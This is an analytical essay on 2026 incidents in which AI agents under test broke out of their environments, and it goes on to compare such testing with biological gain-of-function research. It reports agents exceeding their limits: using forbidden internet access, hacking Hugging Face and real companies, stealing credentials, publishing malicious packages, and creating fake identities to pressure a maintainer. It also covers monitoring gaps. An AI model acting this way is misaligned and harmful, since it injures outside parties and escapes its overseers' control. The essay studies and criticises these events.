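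Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. When OpenAI (2026) first admitted its part on July 21, it said the models had sought the test solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly looking for information about the automatic scorer, because they could already generate the answers but expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. The scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their results.

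Wijk and Cotra work for the evaluator METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. They spent six days at OpenAI and did not examine the earlier events in training. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. But they saw more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, so their account of the motive is probably better supported than the company's first explanation.

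Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruders reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but it reported no evidence of tampering with public models. OpenAI later found that some agents had copied private test data into a public dataset, used four accounts on other services, and gained control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of AI and announced it on July 16, without knowing who was responsible. Safeguards on commercial AI models blocked its requests for help analyzing the attack because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company used an open-weight model instead. OpenAI received its own alert on July 19 and linked it to the intrusion a day later.

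OpenAI could have noticed much earlier. In late May, one of its teams had seen an agent using a message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. In early July, after an outage, security staff rebuilt the internal server, which erased the first message board, but the people in charge had not understood what the board was. The tests resumed and the agents made a new one. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company's report describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

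Joshua Saxe, a security specialist who formerly worked at Meta, called this kind of testing "totally normal" in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*. But the reduced safeguards seem to have mattered. OpenAI found in later experiments that restoring ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could make attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times rarer. It also did not use its system for monitoring models' written reasoning in these tests, though the system would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. The problem was not confined to dangerous-capability tests, however, since the first message board and the first escapes to the internet occurred during training.

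### Incidents in Irregular's test environments

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) describes three cases in which its models broke into real systems. All three happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to retrieve hidden data from a simulated network. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that supplied the test environments. The usual classifiers and monitoring were off, although the models kept their safety training.

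In the most damaging case, a real company had the same name as the fictional target. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the company in four runs, taking credentials and reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's systems. In the third case, an unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one business, then stopped after concluding in its written reasoning that the target was real. The two victims Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions.

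These cases involved six runs, or about one in 23,500 of those reviewed. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that its earlier search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, but it withdrew much of that explanation in a later assessment. Mythos 5 had repeatedly described the internet as simulated despite strong evidence that it was real. When researchers replayed the episode with clearer evidence, the model usually continued, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, which seems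 right but does not excuse the models' behavior.

An OpenAI model also exploited a real website during a capture-the-flag test run in one of Irregular's environments. The website's address matched the name of the test's fictional target, and the model then used credentials it found to operate the site. The test again had reduced safeguards and unintended internet access. Irregular told OpenAI about the incident on July 29 and found no damage beyond the site's own data (OpenAI, 2026).

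Meta reported a similar break-in. Adding up the companies' announcements could count the same cause more than once. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the break-ins to a single test scenario and denies that they were "materially separate incidents". The scenario was meant to measure whether a model could help a disloyal employee reach a company database. The computer scientist Alan Woodward disagreed in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, arguing that a shared cause does not turn several break-ins into one. Woodward has the better argument, and Anthropic had also reported that each of its three July cases came from a different scenario, which is hard to reconcile with Irregular's account.

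### The British test

In a test that began on July 25, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had seven models attack a new simulated network and an older one to compare the two networks. It deliberately gave the models access to the open internet, as a human attacker would have, and switched off the developers' hacking classifiers. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 actions outside the limits of the test, in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

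In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. The institute found no real-world harm, though people outside the test had to deal with the deception. Nobody was watching the agents' actions as they happened, but on July 28 the institute's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and staff shut down the runs within about an hour.

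Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs. That rate is far higher than in Anthropic's own review, but the review covered many different tests and models. The agents in the British tests also had open internet access, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible without breaking the rules. The mistake only partly explains the misbehavior, because agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed.

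Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues later replayed the test in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The institute no longer allows open internet access by default.

### What outsiders could learn from the tests

The testing itself caused the break-ins. Better isolation could have prevented most of them, but it would not have made the results any less dangerous to publish. The knowledge gained from testing could also cause harm if an attacker used a published method, a leaked dataset or a stolen model, perhaps long after the test had ended. None of the incident reports describes such a case, but this is only weak reassurance because attackers rarely disclose where they learned something.

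One small example between models occurred during the British test, when GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public view. A human attacker could presumably have found the token too.

The investigations have also added to public knowledge. Anthropic released a lightly redacted record of Mythos 5's malicious-package run for others to study, which may help attackers as well as defenders. OpenAI reported the flaws in its internal server to the software's maker, which can now fix them for other customers.

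The unreleased model that led the Hugging Face attack would probably be more useful to an attacker than any of these records. OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted it. But the company had built the model during ordinary research, and the July test only revealed what it could do.

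## Where the comparison between biology and AI holds and where it fails

Some writers compare dangerous-capability research on AI with gain-of-function research to borrow biology's safeguards, and others to criticize AI companies for lacking them. By 2022, contributors to the forum LessWrong were asking whether AI gain-of-function research existed and what precautions it would need. An undated forum post, *Is there a case for AI gain-of-function research?*, tentatively proposed training models to show failures that researchers had only imagined, so that regulators would know when to expect them. It also warned that malicious developers could probably reuse such results more easily than results from biology.

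In *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023) propose extending dual-use review, which screens research that could also serve harmful ends, to language models. They adapt seven categories of worrying experiment that the US biosecurity board drew up in 2007, which are similar to the seven outcomes in the July 2026 policy. Some categories translate well, since helping a germ evade detection resembles helping a hacker disguise malicious code. Others become vague. The category for changing which species a germ can infect, for example, becomes one about the falling cost of models, which lets more people misuse them. Grinbaum and Adomaitis conclude that "powerful generative AI research" in general belongs under this kind of review. That is broader than the biology categories, which were useful because they picked out a few experiments from a large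 and mostly harmless field.

*Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025) applies the same tradition more narrowly, to models that work with biological data. It proposes testing first for abilities that could help start a pandemic, rather than relying on a list of known germs, because a list misses anything new. The comparison with biology works better here because the danger is still an organism.

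The virologist Angela Rasmussen (2026) uses the comparison to criticize AI companies in *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn’t Throw Bioweapons*, a satire that retells the year's AI incidents as virus leaks from competing laboratories and imagines the public demanding outside oversight. Rasmussen adds that real virologists work under institutional, local, federal and sometimes international rules and "are not allowed to take catastrophic risks". The complaint about a double standard is fair, but the claim about catastrophic risks is harder to accept after the ferret experiments, whose dangers scientists still dispute.

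*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane et al., 2023) favors testing models but lists four hazards: testing can spread dangerous capabilities, put pressure on competitors, produce models that only look safe, and cause harm during the tests. Biology has no close equivalent of a model that only looks safe. A developer can train a model to pass a safety test without making it safe, much as Volkswagen built cars to pass emissions tests, but a pathogen does not become less harmful while it is being measured. The paper limits its comparison with gain-of-function research to work that makes a model dangerous by methods new enough to count as research in their own right. Most testing does not involve such work.

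### Dangers that would exist anyway

Nobody had a bird flu virus that spread through the air between ferrets until scientists made one. AI companies, by contrast, build models that are good at programming and biology because customers pay for them, and dangerous abilities can come with the useful ones. If a tester finds that a finished model can break into a network, the model already had that ability before the test, and the company would not have known about it without testing.

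This is a good argument for ordinary testing, but the line between finding an ability and creating one is not always clear. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, had existed for many months before researchers showed that it performed significantly better when prompted to reason step by step. A new elicitation method like this can make an existing model more useful to everyone, including attackers. Just knowing that an ability exists may help them too. Shevlane and colleagues recall the saying that the most valuable secret about the atomic bomb in the 1940s was that it was possible.

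Worst-case training is a harder case. OpenAI made new versions of gpt-oss, although anyone with the skill could have made them once the company released the model. It was therefore measuring a danger that its own release would create. The test was worth running because OpenAI could still have decided against the release, but for the same reason the company could not treat the danger as inevitable.

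Model organisms are even harder to justify, because researchers create the fault on purpose. The best argument for them is that nobody can test a remedy without a fault to try it on. If such faults will appear in more powerful systems anyway, creating one in a weaker laboratory model adds little risk. The experiments with insecure code support this argument for one kind of fault, since a developer could easily include bad code in the training data by accident. The argument is weaker for an elaborate deception that might never arise unless somebody trained a model to practice it.

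AI researchers can sometimes study a harmless substitute for dangerous behavior. To learn whether reviewers would catch a model sabotaging software, they can train the model to insert a bug that deletes one worthless file. Substitutes could also help in biology, where scientists usually have to make a new virus or protein designed by AI to learn whether it works, and making it risks an accident. According to Pannu and colleagues, the US government has therefore asked for "peaceful proxy" tests, which should measure a dangerous ability by way of a safer one. A substitute is useful only if success at the safe task predicts success at the dangerous one.

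### What can escape

A virus that escapes from a laboratory can copy itself and spread from person to person without anyone's help. A model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are just as easy to copy and as hard to take back once released, but they do nothing until someone runs them on a suitable computer.

Released weights also give other people unlimited time to remove the safeguards. *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2024) describes a genetic-sequence model whose developers had excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from its training data. Within a few weeks, other scientists had trained the public model further on these viruses. They needed much less computing power than the original developers because they started with a finished model.

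A published method spreads as easily as any other text, but not every reader can use it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply a finding but not to discover it themselves. Coding agents have probably widened that zone by lowering the skill needed to apply a paper. For example, Lukosiute reproduced a red-team result in two days without any background in biology.

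An AI agent can do damage without an attacker. *Is there a case for AI gain-of-function research?* described accidents as less likely in AI than in biology because someone would have to deliberately insert a dangerous component into a model. That was reasonable for the component the post discussed, but the 2026 break-ins show that it does not hold for agents with tools and an internet connection, since nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic had decided to attack a real company.

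Still, an escaped agent is easier to stop than a virus as long as it runs on its operator's computers. UK AISI ended its July incident by shutting down the runs. Rasmussen's satire fairly criticizes poor containment but overstates the consequences, because the break-ins did not spread from victim to victim as an infection does. A closer equivalent of a pandemic would be a model that copied itself onto other people's machines and kept going. Shevlane and colleagues warned that a badly managed test for that ability "could end in actual proliferation".

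### How quickly a finding becomes a defense

Publishing information about a danger is most useful when defenders can act on it before attackers do. Shevlane and Dafoe observe that programmers can often fix a software flaw within weeks, that the fix usually removes the problem completely, and that many computers install it automatically. Security researchers therefore commonly warn the software's maker and then publish. In biology, defenders cannot count on such a fix. Decades of research have not produced a vaccine against HIV, and knowing how to make a dangerous virus does not by itself give anyone a way to protect people from it.

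Habits from computer security can do harm in other fields. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to give up the master-key system, and locksmiths accused the researcher of irresponsibility.

Shevlane and Dafoe expected much of AI misuse to resemble the locks, because AI can imitate people, and societies are slow to change their habits. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited the habit of trusting a familiar voice, which no software update can remove. Detectors are a limited defense. When the developers of Grover, a model built to write fake news, filtered its articles through a detector, the articles that got past it were harder to recognize. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security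 in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws would.

They were writing in 2020, when the debate was about models that wrote text. The hacking tests of 2026 turn up ordinary software flaws, which defenders can fix fairly quickly. OpenAI's report to the maker of its internal server software is an example. But if a test shows that a model can help design a pathogen, defenders are left with biology's slow remedies. The developer can add a filter to the version it runs, but not to copies people have already downloaded, and a filter doesn't help someone already infected. The case for publishing a result therefore depends more on the kind of harm than on whether AI was involved.

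### Intent and rivalry

Defensive and offensive work look as similar in AI as they do in biology. One developer can use a set of hacking problems to measure a model's skill, and another can use the same problems to train a model to hack. Someone looking only at the problems could not tell which use their owner intended.

Intent matters less between companies because they already know that their rivals are building powerful models, and why. Shevlane and colleagues worry about competition. A company that shares test results before a release may reveal how good its next product is, and a rival that learns it is behind may rush its own product and spend less time on safety. This is a prediction, and they give no example of a company reacting this way. They suggest that companies promptly tell each other about unexpected faults, but report dangerous abilities only when a model passes a high threshold.

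Anthropic has acted on a similar worry. On November 5, 2026, the evaluator METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which examines how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR reports that it could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other developers.

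A British parliamentary committee then asked about the redactions. In a letter of December 4, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, declined to give the committee the unredacted report and accepted that the omissions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". American biodefense agencies faced the same difficulty when they kept projects secret. If the evidence would help rivals catch up, Anthropic has both a safety reason and a commercial reason to withhold it, and outsiders can't tell how much each contributed to the decision.

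Rivalry can also encourage openness. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to give independent evaluators the access of an employee after Anthropic had promised the same. A company gains customers and political goodwill by appearing at least as safe as its competitor, whereas a country that suspects its rival of running a secret weapons program gains little by copying that rival's declarations.

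There is much less evidence about governments. A foreign official who heard that UK AISI had set models to attack a network could not tell from the test alone whether Britain wanted to prevent such attacks or carry them out. The institute's published account of its mistakes should offer some reassurance, since a secret offensive program would be unlikely to publish one. But a suspicious government could still note the skills involved, as Soviet officials did with a largely open American biodefense program. It is not known whether any state has expanded its offensive work because of another's AI safety tests.

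### Review before the work begins

American biology now has a review before experiments begin, at least for federally funded work. AI research is mostly exempt because the July 2026 policy excludes most purely computational work. A tester can therefore ask a model to design a dangerous virus without breaking the policy's funding ban.

The exemption makes some sense because a design on a computer cannot infect anyone. But the design can be stolen or published, and the policy lets the developer decide whether to create it. Evaluators may also be unable to tell whether a model's design works if the government refuses to fund the laboratory experiment that would settle it.

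Removing the exemption would not bring most AI companies under review. Grinbaum and Adomaitis point out that dual-use rules depend largely on control of public funding, which the big AI developers do not need. Laws could also control the step from design to organism. Nextgov reported that in June 2026 Altman and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, were among the signers of an open letter asking for laws that would require companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Pannu and colleagues considered such screening critical but insufficient, because people in places without it could still use a published design.

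Outside review of AI companies rests mainly on voluntary agreements. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. The six researchers have company laptops, office space and about the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes but can require it to remove information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and details of how models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. The terms for METR's November assessment allowed broader redactions, because Anthropic could remove any information that was not already public.

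OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16 and announced agreements for Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce to work inside the company. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors. The team has access only within an agreed scope, but it may explain those limits in public. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for faults such as deception.

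NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz welcomed the pilot but also thought it fell short of that promise.

Even this limited access is better than testing a finished model just before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. The right to describe redactions is also stronger than anything in the biological treaty's declarations, which let the United States leave out three projects without saying so. But the company still chooses its examiners, and they assess and report on its work rather than approve experiments in advance.

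Advance approval may suit dangerous-capability tests better than AI research in general. Whittlestone and Ovadya suggested assessing risks before a project starts, as ethics boards do in medicine, but conceded that this is difficult when researchers are developing general abilities with many possible uses (*The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, 2019). Someone planning a hacking test, however, already knows what danger to look for. A reviewer could ask which safeguards will be off, who has checked that the test network is isolated, and who will monitor the test. For the tests of July 2026, the answers to at least some of those questions would have been poor.

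### When the harm is likely anyway

Under the inequality introduced earlier, q × s > r × (1 − s), the case for testing depends heavily on how likely the danger is without the research. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance in a given year of some serious harm from AI even without the research, and that testing would avert only 5% of the loss. The left side is then 2.5%, and testing reduces the expected loss if the risk it adds, r, is below about 2.6%. With q at 1% and the same s, the limit on r was about 0.053%, one-fiftieth as high. Averting a small share of a likely disaster saves more, on average, than averting the same share of an unlikely one, while the harm from a leak stays the same.

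Testing can be worthwhile even if it causes frequent small accidents. If a testing program were certain to cause a break-in every year, but each break-in did a hundredth as much damage as the harm the program was guarding against, the break-ins would count as an r of 1%, and testing would still be worthwhile. It would no longer be worthwhile if each did a thirtieth as much damage, because r would then be about 3.3%.

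This argument assumes that the research does not affect q. That is roughly true when a health agency studies a natural disease or a government studies another country's weapon. But an AI company helps create the risk it measures. Elicitation methods may improve its products, and a reassuring score may lead it to release a model sooner. If testing raises q in these ways, the increase has the same effect in the inequality as a leak. In this example, the benefit disappears once q reaches about 52.6%, even if nothing leaks.

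The company's other work can have a much larger effect than its testing. Suppose its models raise q from 10% to 50%. Testing that averts 5% of the loss would reduce the expected loss to 47.5% of the full harm, compared with 10% if the company had never built the models. The tests would be worth doing, but they would not justify building the models. The pace of development is not fixed either. According to White, METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research.

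A company can reply that its competitors would build similar models anyway, so q would be high whatever it did. Whittlestone and Ovadya take this kind of argument seriously but note that even a delay can give others time to prepare defenses. Shevlane and Dafoe reject it as a reason to publish. They want researchers to consider which decision they would like to see "rolled out across the whole field", and the same question applies to building models. If each company treats its rivals' models as a fixed background risk, each can show that its own testing is worthwhile, even though together they created most of the risk.
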